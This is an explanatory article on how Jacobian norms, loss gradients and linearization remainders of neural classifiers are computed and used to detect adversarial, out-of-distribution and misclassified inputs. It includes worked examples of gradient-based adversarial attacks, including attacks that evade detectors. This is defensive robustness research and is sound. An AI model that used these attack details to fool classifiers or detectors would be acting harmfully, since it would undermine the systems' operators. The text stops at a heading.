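# Jacobian-Based Sensitivity of a Neural Network at a Single Input, and Its Use in Detecting Adversarial and Unusual Inputs

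## Classifiers, suspect inputs and detection scores

The sensitivity of a neural network at a given input is how much its outputs change when that input changes slightly. One way to measure it is to run the network on the input and on a slightly altered copy, then compare the outputs. Another is to compute the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input's coordinates, which predicts the difference between the outputs when the alteration is very small. Researchers have tried to use both as warning signs, hoping that unusual sensitivity indicates an input that somebody has tampered with, one unlike the training data, or one that the network is about to get wrong.

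### From an input to a label

Most of this work concerns classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier for handwritten digits takes in the brightness of every pixel and picks one of ten digits. Its last layer computes one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits, written $z_1(x), \dots, z_c(x)$ for an input $x$ and $c$ classes, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

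$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The probabilities are positive and sum to one, and the label is the class with the highest probability. The exponential function preserves order, so that class also has the highest logit, as *IPGuard* (2019) explains in describing a way to fingerprint a network by its behaviour near the boundary between classes. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the decision depends only on the differences between logits. *Dynamics to decision* (2026), a mathematical study of class boundaries, makes this point in a more general form.

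The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two or more classes tie for the highest score; *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) gives this definition formally. Some papers, including *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), define the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs where their scores are equal. With three or more classes, that set can include inputs where a third class outscores both, and crossing the boundary there does not change the label.

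A very small network makes all of this easy to check by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two classes:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2), \quad z_1 = 3h_1, \quad z_2 = 4h_2$$

At the point $A = (2, 1)$, the hidden units are also $(2, 1)$ and the logits are $(6, 4)$. The softmax gives $e^6/(e^6 + e^4) \approx 0.881$ for class 1 and about 0.119 for class 2, so the label is class 1. Where both inputs are positive, the decision boundary is the line $3x_1 = 4x_2$. Where neither is positive, both logits are zero, so the two classes tie over a quarter of the plane. This is an oddity of such a simple network, but it shows that there can be a region where small changes to the input have no effect on the output.

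### Three kinds of suspect input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Suppose the true class of $A$ is 1. An attacker who moves it a distance of 0.5, to $(1.7, 1.4)$, changes the logits to $(5.1, 5.6)$ and the predicted class to 2. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did the same to real networks, following up a discovery by Szegedy and colleagues. They changed the brightness of every pixel in images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction increased the network's loss. People can still read the altered digits easily, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

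An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data, such as a landscape photograph given to a classifier of digits. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). An out-of-distribution input may have no correct class, but the softmax probabilities must still sum to one. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a digit classifier, the top class received an average probability of 91%. The small network has the same problem. If its training data all lay between 0 and 5 on both axes, the point $(40, 1)$ would be far outside them, but the network gives it logits of $(120, 4)$ and a probability of class 1 that is indistinguishable from 1.

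A network also misclassifies some ordinary inputs, which are unaltered and come from the same source as the training data. How often this happens depends heavily on the task. The classifiers that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained misclassified 1.69% of test images for MNIST, 4.96% for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 20.7% for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes).

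There is no strong reason to expect one score to flag all of these. An adversarial example is usually very close to a normal input, an out-of-distribution input may be far from all the training data, and an ordinary error can lie among the normal data. So a result for one kind of suspect input should not count as evidence about another.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector computes a score $s(x)$ for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The simplest score, and the usual baseline, is one minus the highest softmax probability, which at $A$ comes to about 0.119. (If suspect inputs tend to have low scores, one flips the sign.)

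At a given threshold, a detector's detection rate is the share of suspect inputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs it flags. Papers often call these the "true positive rate" and "false positive rate". Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so every threshold is a compromise between catching more suspect inputs and flagging fewer normal ones.

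Designers often set the threshold using only normal data, since they cannot collect future attacks or strange inputs in advance. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) set the threshold for their detector of adversarial images by scoring $n$ normal images that were not used to build the detector. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and, for a desired false-alarm rate $\alpha$, use the score at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the target on average, provided that future normal inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. With 5,000 images and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 4,751st score, and the detector raised false alarms for 5.58% of another 5,000 normal images. When Yun and colleagues severely changed the normal images, the old threshold could flag too many of them, and only resetting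 it with fresh normal data from the new source brought the rate back to about 5%.

The procedure does not set the detection rate, which for adversarial examples depends on the attack, and above all on what the attacker knows. An uninformed attacker knows the classifier but not the detector, while an informed attacker knows both and can search for an input that fools both. Papers often call these settings grey-box and white-box, but *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) uses "white-box" for full knowledge of the classifier alone, so the label needs checking each time. In tests by Yun and colleagues, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%, informed attackers got past both classifier and detector on roughly 77 to 79% of the images that the classifier had originally classified correctly. An attacker who could only query the classifier's outputs, 1,000 times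 per image, succeeded on about 2%. This attacker also knew less about the classifier, so ignorance of the detector does not explain the whole difference.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, most papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen suspect input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. For example, if two suspect inputs score 5 and 3, and three normal ones score 4, 2 and 1, the suspect input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

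The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can work well as a detector even if its values are useless as measures of confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel found an average top probability of 86% on the digits that their MNIST classifier got wrong. But the correctly classified digits tended to have still higher probabilities, and the top probability separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.97. Sensitivity scores can likewise work as detectors, although their values depend on the units of the inputs and outputs and mean little until one compares them with values for normal data.

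### Why a good AUROC may not suffice

The AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, including rates of 30% or 60% that no one would accept in practice. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector of malicious chatbot prompts that had an AUROC of 0.918 on one family of attacks but caught 0.2% of those attacks at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. For this reason many evaluations now give the detection rate at a stated, low false-alarm rate, as *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) recommends for safety-critical uses.

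The rarity of suspect inputs causes a different problem, which a low false-alarm rate does not automatically cure. The AUROC compares one suspect input with one normal input, as if the two arrived equally often. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) tested this directly, for a different type of classifier: the AUROC of its detector stayed roughly the same whether normal inputs were as common as adversarial ones or ten times as common. The person who has to respond to the alarms cares about something else, namely the share of alarms that are right. This share is the precision. If $\pi$ is the proportion of suspect inputs, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

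$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1 - \pi) F}$$

A detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% is strong by the usual standard. Its AUROC would be 0.99 if the scores of normal and suspect inputs followed bell curves of equal width. But if only 1 input in 10,000 is adversarial, nearly all of its alarms are false. A million inputs would then include 100 adversarial ones, of which the detector flags 95, and 999,900 normal ones, of which it flags 49,995. Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are correct, or about 0.2%.

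Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, since it would add only five correct alarms to the existing 50,000. The false-alarm rate matters much more, and it would have to fall from 5% to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be correct.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and falsely flagged 1 in 100,000 of the other records, two thirds of its alarms would be genuine. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. He expected the person in charge would soon learn to ignore the alarms. False alarms can outnumber true ones even when attacks are much more common than this. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki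 (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and calculated that, if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and how useful a detector seems depends on it. Ordinary errors are often far more common than attacks. If the same detector (95% detection, 5% false alarms) were used to find misclassified images, about 25% of its alarms would be correct at the MNIST classifier's 1.69% error rate, and about 83% at the CIFAR-100 classifier's 20.7% error rate. A score that is unsuitable for detecting rare attacks may therefore still be useful for selecting doubtful cases for human review.

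### Two meanings of "difference of outputs"

Papers on sensitivity use "difference of outputs" and similar phrases for two quantities that are easy to confuse. One is the output difference, which is the change in a network's output between an input and a slightly altered copy of it. If $x_1$ rises by 0.1 at $A$, the logits go from $(6, 4)$ to $(6.3, 4)$, so the output difference is $(0.3, 0)$. Computing it takes two runs of the network, and its size depends on whether one compares logits or probabilities.

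The other quantity is the gap between two class scores at the same input. One such gap is the logit margin, the highest logit minus the second highest, which at $A$ is $6 - 4 = 2$. Computing it takes a single run of the network. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) distinguishes the gap in class outputs from the distance between an input and the nearest decision boundary. A logit gap of 2 does not by itself show how far $A$ must move before its label changes.

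The output difference can be large even when the logit margin does not change. Moving $A$ to $(2.4, 1.3)$ changes the logits to $(7.2, 5.2)$. The output difference is $(1.2, 1.2)$, with a length of about 1.7, more than three times the length of the move. The logit margin is still 2, and both probabilities are unchanged.

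## The Jacobian of a classifier at one input

The Jacobian predicts the output difference for every small move away from an input at once. For a classifier with $d$ input coordinates and $c$ classes, the logit Jacobian $J_z(x)$ has one row per class and one column per coordinate, and its entry in row $i$ and column $k$ is $\partial z_i / \partial x_k$. If the input moves by a small vector $\delta$, the logits become

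$$z(x + \delta) \approx z(x) + J_z(x)\,\delta$$

The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the length of $\delta$. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) therefore treats the Jacobian as the quantity that governs a prediction's stability under small changes. Row $i$ of the Jacobian is the input gradient of one logit, $\nabla z_i$, and column $k$ shows how input coordinate $k$ affects all the logits. An MNIST classifier has 784 input pixels and ten classes, so its Jacobian at a single image has 7,840 entries.

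### Deriving it layer by layer

The small network from the previous section uses the function $\max(0, a)$, known as the rectified linear unit or ReLU. A deeper network of the same type starts from $h^{(0)} = x$ and repeats two steps in each hidden layer $\ell$:

$$a^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}, \qquad h^{(\ell)} = \max(0, a^{(\ell)})$$

The last layer, number $L$, applies its weights and stops, so $z = W^{(L)} h^{(L-1)} + b^{(L)}$.

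Now let the values entering a layer change very slightly. The weights turn this into a change in $a^{(\ell)}$. A unit whose $a$ is positive is active and passes its change on in full. A unit whose $a$ is negative puts out zero both before and after, so it passes on nothing. One can write this as multiplication by a diagonal matrix $D^{(\ell)}$ with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The chain rule then multiplies the layers together:

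$$J_z(x) = W^{(L)} D^{(L-1)} W^{(L-1)} \cdots D^{(1)} W^{(1)}$$

The Jacobian of a ReLU network is therefore a product of its weight matrices, with the rows of inactive units set to zero. The biases $b$ do not appear in the product, but they help decide which units are active. For other activation functions the same formula holds with the slope of the function in place of the ones and zeros, as Hoffman and colleagues show. (A ReLU has no slope at exactly zero, and software normally uses 0 there.)

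In the small network the first weight matrix is the identity and the second has 3 and 4 on its diagonal. At $A = (2, 1)$ both hidden units are active, so

$$J_z(A) = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

At $(2, -1)$ the second unit is inactive and the 4 becomes a 0. Where neither input is positive, the whole matrix is zero. The move from $A$ to $(2.4, 1.3)$ has $\delta = (0.4, 0.3)$, and $J_z(A)\,\delta = (1.2, 1.2)$, which equals the output difference the previous section found by running the network twice. The prediction is exact here because both units stay active along the way. While the set of active units stays the same, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant, and its logit Jacobian does not change. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017) describes this Jacobian as a piecewise constant function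 of the input.

Earlier work on neural networks used the same derivatives. Fu and Chen, in *Sensitivity analysis for input vector in multilayer feedforward neural networks*, derived the Jacobian for networks with sigmoid units, an older activation function, and related it to the weights and the number of layers. According to *Principal Sensitivity Analysis* (Koyamada, Koyama and colleagues, 2014), Zurada and colleagues used such derivatives in the 1990s to find input coordinates that a network could do without, and Kjems and colleagues later drew them as "sensitivity maps" of brain images. A sensitivity map averages the squared derivative for each coordinate over a whole dataset to explain what a network has learned in general. A detector has to assess one input at a time, so it uses the derivatives at that input without averaging.

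### From logits to probabilities

The softmax adds one more link to the chain. Since $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, the derivative of $\log p_i$ with respect to $z_j$ is $1 - p_j$ if $i = j$ and $-p_j$ otherwise. Multiplying by $p_i$ gives the derivative of $p_i$ itself, and putting all of these into a matrix gives the probability Jacobian:

$$J_p(x) = \left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top\right) J_z(x)$$

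Here $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Row $i$ of $J_p$ works out as $p_i(\nabla z_i - \bar g)$, where $\bar g = \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j$ is the average of the logit gradients, weighted by probability. The usual measure of the size of a Jacobian is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so

$$\|J_p\|_F^2 = \sum_i p_i^2 \,\|\nabla z_i - \bar g\|^2$$

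*Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this formula for the last layer of a language model, where the classes are the possible next tokens and the rows of the output weight matrix replace the logit gradients. The algebra is the same for any classifier.

With two classes the formula becomes very simple. The average gradient is $p_1 \nabla z_1 + p_2 \nabla z_2$, so $\nabla z_1 - \bar g = p_2 \nabla(z_1 - z_2)$ and $\nabla z_2 - \bar g = -p_1 \nabla(z_1 - z_2)$. Both terms of the sum then equal $p_1^2 p_2^2 \|\nabla(z_1 - z_2)\|^2$, and

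$$\|J_p\|_F = \sqrt{2}\; p_1 p_2 \,\|\nabla(z_1 - z_2)\|$$

At $A$ the gradient of $z_1 - z_2$ is $(3, -4)$, with length 5, and the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119, so the norm of the small network's probability Jacobian is 0.742. The product $p_1 p_2$ has its maximum of 1/4 on the decision boundary and goes to zero as either probability approaches 1. On the part of the boundary where both inputs are positive, the norm is 1.77. At the altered point $(1.7, 1.4)$ it is 1.66, more than twice its value at $A$. At $(40, 1)$, the point far outside the imagined training data, it is about $3 \times 10^{-50}$. The logit Jacobian is the same matrix at all of these points, with a Frobenius norm of 5.

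So one Jacobian can be large at an input where the other is small, and much of the variation in the probability Jacobian's size can come from confidence alone. Suppose $\nabla(z_1 - z_2)$ has the same length at every input of a two-class problem. Then $\|J_p\|_F$ ranks the inputs exactly as one minus the highest softmax probability does, and the two scores have the same AUROC as detectors. The probability Jacobian can beat that baseline only through differences in the logit gradients across inputs.

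With many classes the norm isn't largest when the network is most uncertain, because the weights in the sum are squared probabilities, which become very small when the probability is spread thinly. If $K$ classes tie and their logit gradients are perpendicular and all of length $g$, the norm is $g\sqrt{K-1}/K$, which is $0.5g$ for two classes, $0.3g$ for ten and about $0.03g$ for a thousand. Liu and colleagues observed this effect in practice. They divided a fixed tolerance by the Frobenius norm to get a "safety radius" for the model's last hidden state, and compared it with the effective number of candidate tokens, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. Over 309 varied prompts the correlation was 0.95, so the output was less sensitive by this measure when the probability was spread more evenly. Over 360 prompts on which the model was confident, the correlation dropped to 0.08, and the radius instead had a correlation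 of 0.62 with the logit margin. A small probability Jacobian can therefore mean that the network is nearly certain or that it is very uncertain.

Papers differ on which Jacobian to use, partly because they use it for different purposes. Varga and colleagues penalised large Jacobians during training and found the logit version more suitable. They suggested that the softmax makes the gradients that drive learning too small. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, found the logit version less informative for predicting how well a trained network would do on new data. They also derived an approximate link between the probability Jacobian and the network's loss at each input. It contains the factor $p(1-p)$ from the two-class formula, where $p$ is now the probability of the correct class. But the derivation drops the dot products between the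 gradients of different logits, which is correct only if those gradients are perpendicular, as they are at $A$. If there were two classes with equal and opposite logit gradients, the true norm of the correct class's row would be $\sqrt{2}$ times what the formula gives. If the gradients were identical, the true norm would be zero, but the formula would still give a positive number.

### The gradient of the loss

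A cheaper measure reduces the outputs to a single number first. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for an input with label $y$ is $-\log p_y$. Its derivative with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j - 1$ when $j$ is the label and $p_j$ otherwise. If $e_y$ is the vector with a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x \left(-\log p_y\right) = J_z(x)^\top (p - e_y)$$

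Varga and colleagues proved this identity to show that penalising the loss gradient amounts to penalising one projection of the logit Jacobian. They traced the gradient penalty to Drucker and LeCun, who introduced it in 1991 as "double backpropagation".

Someone running a detector doesn't know the true label, so the natural substitute is the label that the network predicts. For two classes with class 1 predicted, $p - e_1 = (-p_2, p_2)$, and the gradient is $-p_2 \nabla(z_1 - z_2)$. Its norm is

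$$(1 - p_1)\,\|\nabla(z_1 - z_2)\|$$

At $A$ the gradient is $(-0.358, 0.477)$ and its norm is $0.119 \times 5 = 0.596$. Moving the input in the direction of the gradient raises the loss fastest. The attacker in the previous section moved $A$ in this direction, by $(-0.3, 0.4)$. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same gradient on their digits, but kept only the sign of each coordinate and took the loss at the true label.

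The size of the loss gradient depends strongly on the label used. If the true class of $A$ were 2, the loss gradient at the true label would have a norm of $0.881 \times 5 = 4.40$, more than seven times as large. A confident mistake has a large loss gradient at its true label and a small one at its predicted label, but only the gradient at the predicted label can be computed when the network is in use, because the true label is unknown.

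For two classes, the loss gradient adds little to the probability Jacobian, because the Jacobian's norm is $\sqrt{2}\,p_1$ times the loss gradient's norm, where $p_1$ is the predicted class's probability. With more classes, the Jacobian can contain information that the loss gradient lacks. Since $\nabla(-\log p_y) = -\nabla p_y / p_y$, the loss gradient contains only the predicted class's row of the Jacobian, divided by that class's probability. If a small change to an image moved probability from the second class to the third without changing the predicted class's probability, the effect would appear in the Jacobian but not in the loss gradient.

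### Average directions and the worst direction

The Frobenius norm of $J_z(A)$ is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, but no move of length 1 from $A$ changes the logits by 5. The most that any can achieve is 4, by going straight along $x_2$. This maximum is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Varga and colleagues identify it with the local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the logits can change near the input. For a matrix of rank $r$ the two norms satisfy

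$$\|J\|_2 \le \|J\|_F \le \sqrt{r}\,\|J\|_2$$

The Jacobian's rank cannot exceed the number of classes, so with ten classes the Frobenius norm is at most about 3.2 times the spectral norm. Two-class probabilities sum to one, so the second row of $J_p$ is the negative of the first. The rank is therefore at most one, and the two norms are equal. Both norms of $J_p(A)$ are 0.742.

The direction of fastest change also depends on whether one measures the logits or the probabilities. At $A$ the logits change fastest along $(0, 1)$, but the probabilities change fastest along $(3, -4)$ or its opposite. Along $(4, 3)$, the direction of the earlier move to $(2.4, 1.3)$, the logits change by about 3.4 per unit of distance and the probabilities do not change.

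Novak and colleagues gave the Frobenius norm a more concrete meaning, as the effect of random noise. Let each coordinate of $\delta$ be an independent Gaussian variable with mean zero and a small variance $\varepsilon$. To first order the output changes by $J\delta$, and the expected squared length of that change is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|^2 = \sum_i \sum_{j,k} J_{ij} J_{ik}\, \mathbb{E}[\delta_j \delta_k] = \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2 = \varepsilon \,\|J\|_F^2$$

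The middle step works because $\mathbb{E}[\delta_j \delta_k]$ is zero when $j \ne k$ and $\varepsilon$ when $j = k$. This requires the noise to have mean zero, the same variance in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates, but it need not be Gaussian. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to $A$ gives $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so the expected squared change in the logits is 0.25, and a typical change is about 0.5 in length. A typical change in the probabilities is about 0.074 in length.

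This average can be far from the worst case when there are many coordinates. If $\delta$ has length 1 and a random direction, the root-mean-square change in the output is $\|J\|_F / \sqrt{d}$. At $A$ this is 3.5, not much below the worst case of 4. For an MNIST classifier it is $\|J\|_F / 28$, but the spectral norm is at least $\|J\|_F / \sqrt{10}$, so the worst direction changes the logits at least 8.8 times as much as a typical random one. An attacker who can compute gradients therefore has little reason to choose a direction at random. Hoffman and colleagues compared four ways of altering images until a network got them wrong, and found that white noise was the least effective and the attack that searched most thoroughly for a bad direction was the most effective.

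The typical Jacobian norm depends heavily on the network. Hoffman and colleagues trained one type of digit classifier with no penalty and with a penalty on the Jacobian. With no penalty, test accuracy was 98.9% and the average logit Jacobian norm on test images was 32.9. With the penalty, accuracy was 99.0% and the average norm was 1.1. A norm of 10 would be low for the first network and extremely high for the second, even though the two are about equally accurate.

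### What a single norm hides

A norm adds up the sensitivity to all input coordinates and discards how it is distributed among them. This matters when an attacker, or a faulty sensor, can change only a few coordinates. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, using neural operators, which learn to replace a physical simulation rather than to classify inputs. Their networks took 102 numbers describing a heat exchanger (the inlet velocity and temperature, and the heat flux at 100 points along a wall) and predicted pressure and velocity at 3,977 points.

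Roy and colleagues took the length $s_i$ of each column of the Jacobian, which measures how strongly input $i$ affects the whole prediction, and defined an effective number of sensitive inputs:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

$d_{\text{eff}}$ equals 1 if a single input has all the influence and $d$ if all the inputs have the same influence. At $A$ the logit Jacobian has columns of length 3 and 4, so $d_{\text{eff}} = 49/25 = 1.96$. The researchers then searched for physically plausible changes to one or a few inputs that would shift the prediction by at least 30%. All four types of network they tested had errors of about 1.5% or less on ordinary data.

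| Network | Effective number of sensitive inputs | Mean column length | Attack success, one input changed | Attack success, up to three changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 17.1% | 94.5% |
| NOMAD | 31.32 | 0.0022 | 8.6% | 22.6% |
| MIMONet | 31.93 | 0.0023 | 9.4% | 13.1% |

S-DeepONet is by far the easiest to attack through three inputs, but total sensitivity does not predict this. The Frobenius norm of a Jacobian is $\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$, which one can calculate from the mean column length and $d_{\text{eff}}$. It is roughly 0.03 for POD-DeepONet and 0.04 for each of the others. These values need some caution because Roy and colleagues give the same figures for mean column length in an appendix as the combined length of all the columns, and they can't be both. If the appendix is right, S-DeepONet has only about a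 third of MIMONet's total sensitivity, which makes the total an even worse predictor.

Concentration predicts attack success better, though not perfectly. When one input was changed, attacks succeeded more often on the two networks whose sensitivity was concentrated in a few inputs. But changing more inputs barely raised the success rate on POD-DeepONet, the most concentrated network, because its other inputs had hardly any effect. POD-DeepONet also builds every prediction from 32 fixed patterns, and Roy and colleagues argue that this limits how wrong it can become. They conclude that concentration and magnitude both matter. They compared networks using values averaged over 50 test cases, so their results do not establish that $d_{\text{eff}}$ would pick out suspect inputs to a single classifier. The results do show that networks whose Jacobians have similar norms can differ greatly in how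 vulnerable they are to attack.

### Computing the Jacobian and what it costs

Automatic differentiation software can compute the Jacobian without multiplying out the layer matrices. For any fixed vector $v$ with one entry per class, it returns $J_z^\top v$ in one backward pass through the network, because this product is the gradient of the number $v \cdot z(x)$. If $v$ has a 1 for one class and zeros elsewhere, the pass returns that class's row of the Jacobian. The full logit Jacobian therefore takes one backward pass per class, which means ten for MNIST or CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Converting this to the probability Jacobian takes only a small matrix multiplication. The loss gradient takes one pass regardless of the number of classes.

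Once the full Jacobian $J$ has been computed, its spectral norm also takes little computation when there are few classes. It is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $J J^\top$, a ten-by-ten matrix for ten classes. Varga and colleagues called the spectral norm infeasible to calculate directly, but they were considering it as a penalty that would be recomputed at every training step.

The same software can also compute a Jacobian-vector product, which takes a direction $\delta$ in the input space and returns $J\delta$, the predicted output difference, in one forward sweep. Choosing $\delta$ along a single coordinate gives one column of $J$. Computing $J$ by rows takes less computation for image classifiers, which have far more pixels than classes, while columns are more efficient for a network with few inputs and many outputs. Roy and colleagues estimated their column lengths from 30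 random projections per test case because their networks had 15,908 outputs, but 102 Jacobian-vector products would have given the exact values.

Random projections can also estimate the Frobenius norm without computing every row. If $v$ is a random vector of length 1 with one entry per class, the average of $v v^\top$ is the identity matrix divided by $c$, and so

$$\|J\|_F^2 = c\;\mathbb{E}\,\|J^\top v\|^2$$

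Hoffman and colleagues draw one or a few such vectors, run a backward pass for each, and average the results. The factor $c$ is easy to leave out, and one of their displayed formulas omits it, although their derivation and algorithm include it. Drawing each entry of $v$ from a standard normal distribution, without rescaling $v$ to length 1, removes the need for the factor.

Hoffman and colleagues found that training with a single projection per image produced networks nearly identical to those trained with the exact norm, and took only about 1.3 times as long as usual training. That success depended on averaging over batches of 100 images, where the individual errors largely cancel. A detector that scores one image has no batch to average over. At $A$, a single projection gives an estimate of the squared norm between 18 and 32, while the correct value is 25. Hoffman and colleagues showed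 that the variance of one estimate, divided by the square of the correct value, is at most $2(c-1)/(c+2)$. The worst case occurs when all the sensitivity lies in one direction. For ten classes, the standard deviation of a single estimate could then exceed the correct value, and reducing it to 10% of that value would take 150 projections. Ten backward passes give the exact answer, so random projection makes no sense for a detector with ten classes. With a thousand classes, the worst case needs about 200 projections, compared with 1,000 backward passes for the exact answer.

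One can also draw the random vectors in the input space, since by the noise formula the average of $\|J\delta\|^2$ equals $\|J\|_F^2$ when each coordinate of $\delta$ has variance 1. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives algorithms for both versions. Working in the input space lets one leave out uninteresting directions, such as the direction of $x$ itself, along which an image only becomes brighter or darker. At $A$ that direction accounts for 10.4 of the squared norm of 25. Running the network on an altered copy of the input takes about as much computation as one of these Jacobian-vector products, and it gives the actual output difference instead of a prediction.

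## Measured changes in output compared with the Jacobian's prediction

The Jacobian $J$ at $x$ predicts that the output difference $f(x+\delta) - f(x)$ will be $J\delta$, where $f$ is either the logits or the probabilities. In general, this prediction is exact only in the limit of small moves. As a move in a fixed unit direction $u$ gets shorter, the output difference divided by the length of the move approaches $Ju$. For a move of nonzero length, the prediction can be off by an amount that depends on how much the Jacobian changes between $x$ and $x + \delta$.

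### The remainder as a measure of non-linearity

Taylor's theorem splits the output difference into the Jacobian's prediction and a remainder:

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) = J\delta + R(\delta)$$

The remainder is zero if the output changes at a constant rate along the move. For a smooth output, let $M$ be the largest absolute value of output $i$'s second derivative in the direction of the move, taken over the line segment between the two points. Then $|R_i(\delta)| \le \tfrac{1}{2} M \|\delta\|^2$, so halving the move divides this bound by four.

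Take $\delta = (-0.24, 0.32)$ at the point $A = (2, 1)$ of the small network. The first row of the probability Jacobian is $p_1 p_2 (3, -4) = (0.315, -0.420)$, which predicts that $p_1$ will fall by 0.21, from 0.88 to 0.67. But at the new point, $(1.76, 1.32)$, both logits are 5.28 and $p_1$ is exactly 0.5. It has fallen by 0.38, and the input is now on the decision boundary. Shorter moves in the same direction give better predictions:

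| Length of move | Predicted fall in $p_1$ | Actual fall | Remainder (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.210 | 0.381 | 0.171 |
| 0.2 | 0.105 | 0.150 | 0.045 |
| 0.04 | 0.0210 | 0.0226 | 0.0016 |

The logit Jacobian predicts the change in the logits exactly here, because both hidden units stay active throughout the move. All of the error comes from the softmax, and using the logit Jacobian to predict the new logits before applying the softmax avoids it. In a larger network, the logits also change nonlinearly when a move switches hidden units on or off.

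Researchers have used the remainder mainly in training. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, took the remainder of the loss $\ell$ and looked for its largest value among all moves that change no pixel by more than $\epsilon$:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\delta} \left| \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x) \right|$$

A permitted move $\delta$ therefore changes the loss by at most $|\delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x)$, so a small gradient guarantees a small change only if $\gamma$ is also small. At $A$, with class 1 as the label, the move in the example raises the loss by 0.57, while the gradient predicts a rise of 0.24.

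Qin and colleagues measured $\gamma$ on CIFAR-10 during adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has altered to raise its loss. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255. When it took only one or two gradient steps, $\gamma$ was around 10. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ was around 0.1. An error of 10 in the loss is the difference between giving the correct class a probability near 1 and giving it about 0.00005.

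Qin and colleagues then added $\gamma$ and the predicted change in loss to the training objective as penalties. The resulting network classified 52.8% of test images correctly under their strongest attack, compared with 49.8% for the same type of network after ordinary adversarial training. Its accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points from the weakest attack to the strongest, while the other network's fell by 8.2. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the same kind of approximation error to stop adversarial training from breaking down. Using $\gamma$ as a detection score would take a lot of computation, since finding the maximum requires a separate search for every input. Qin and colleagues used 50 gradient steps when they measured it.

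### How far real classifiers are from linear

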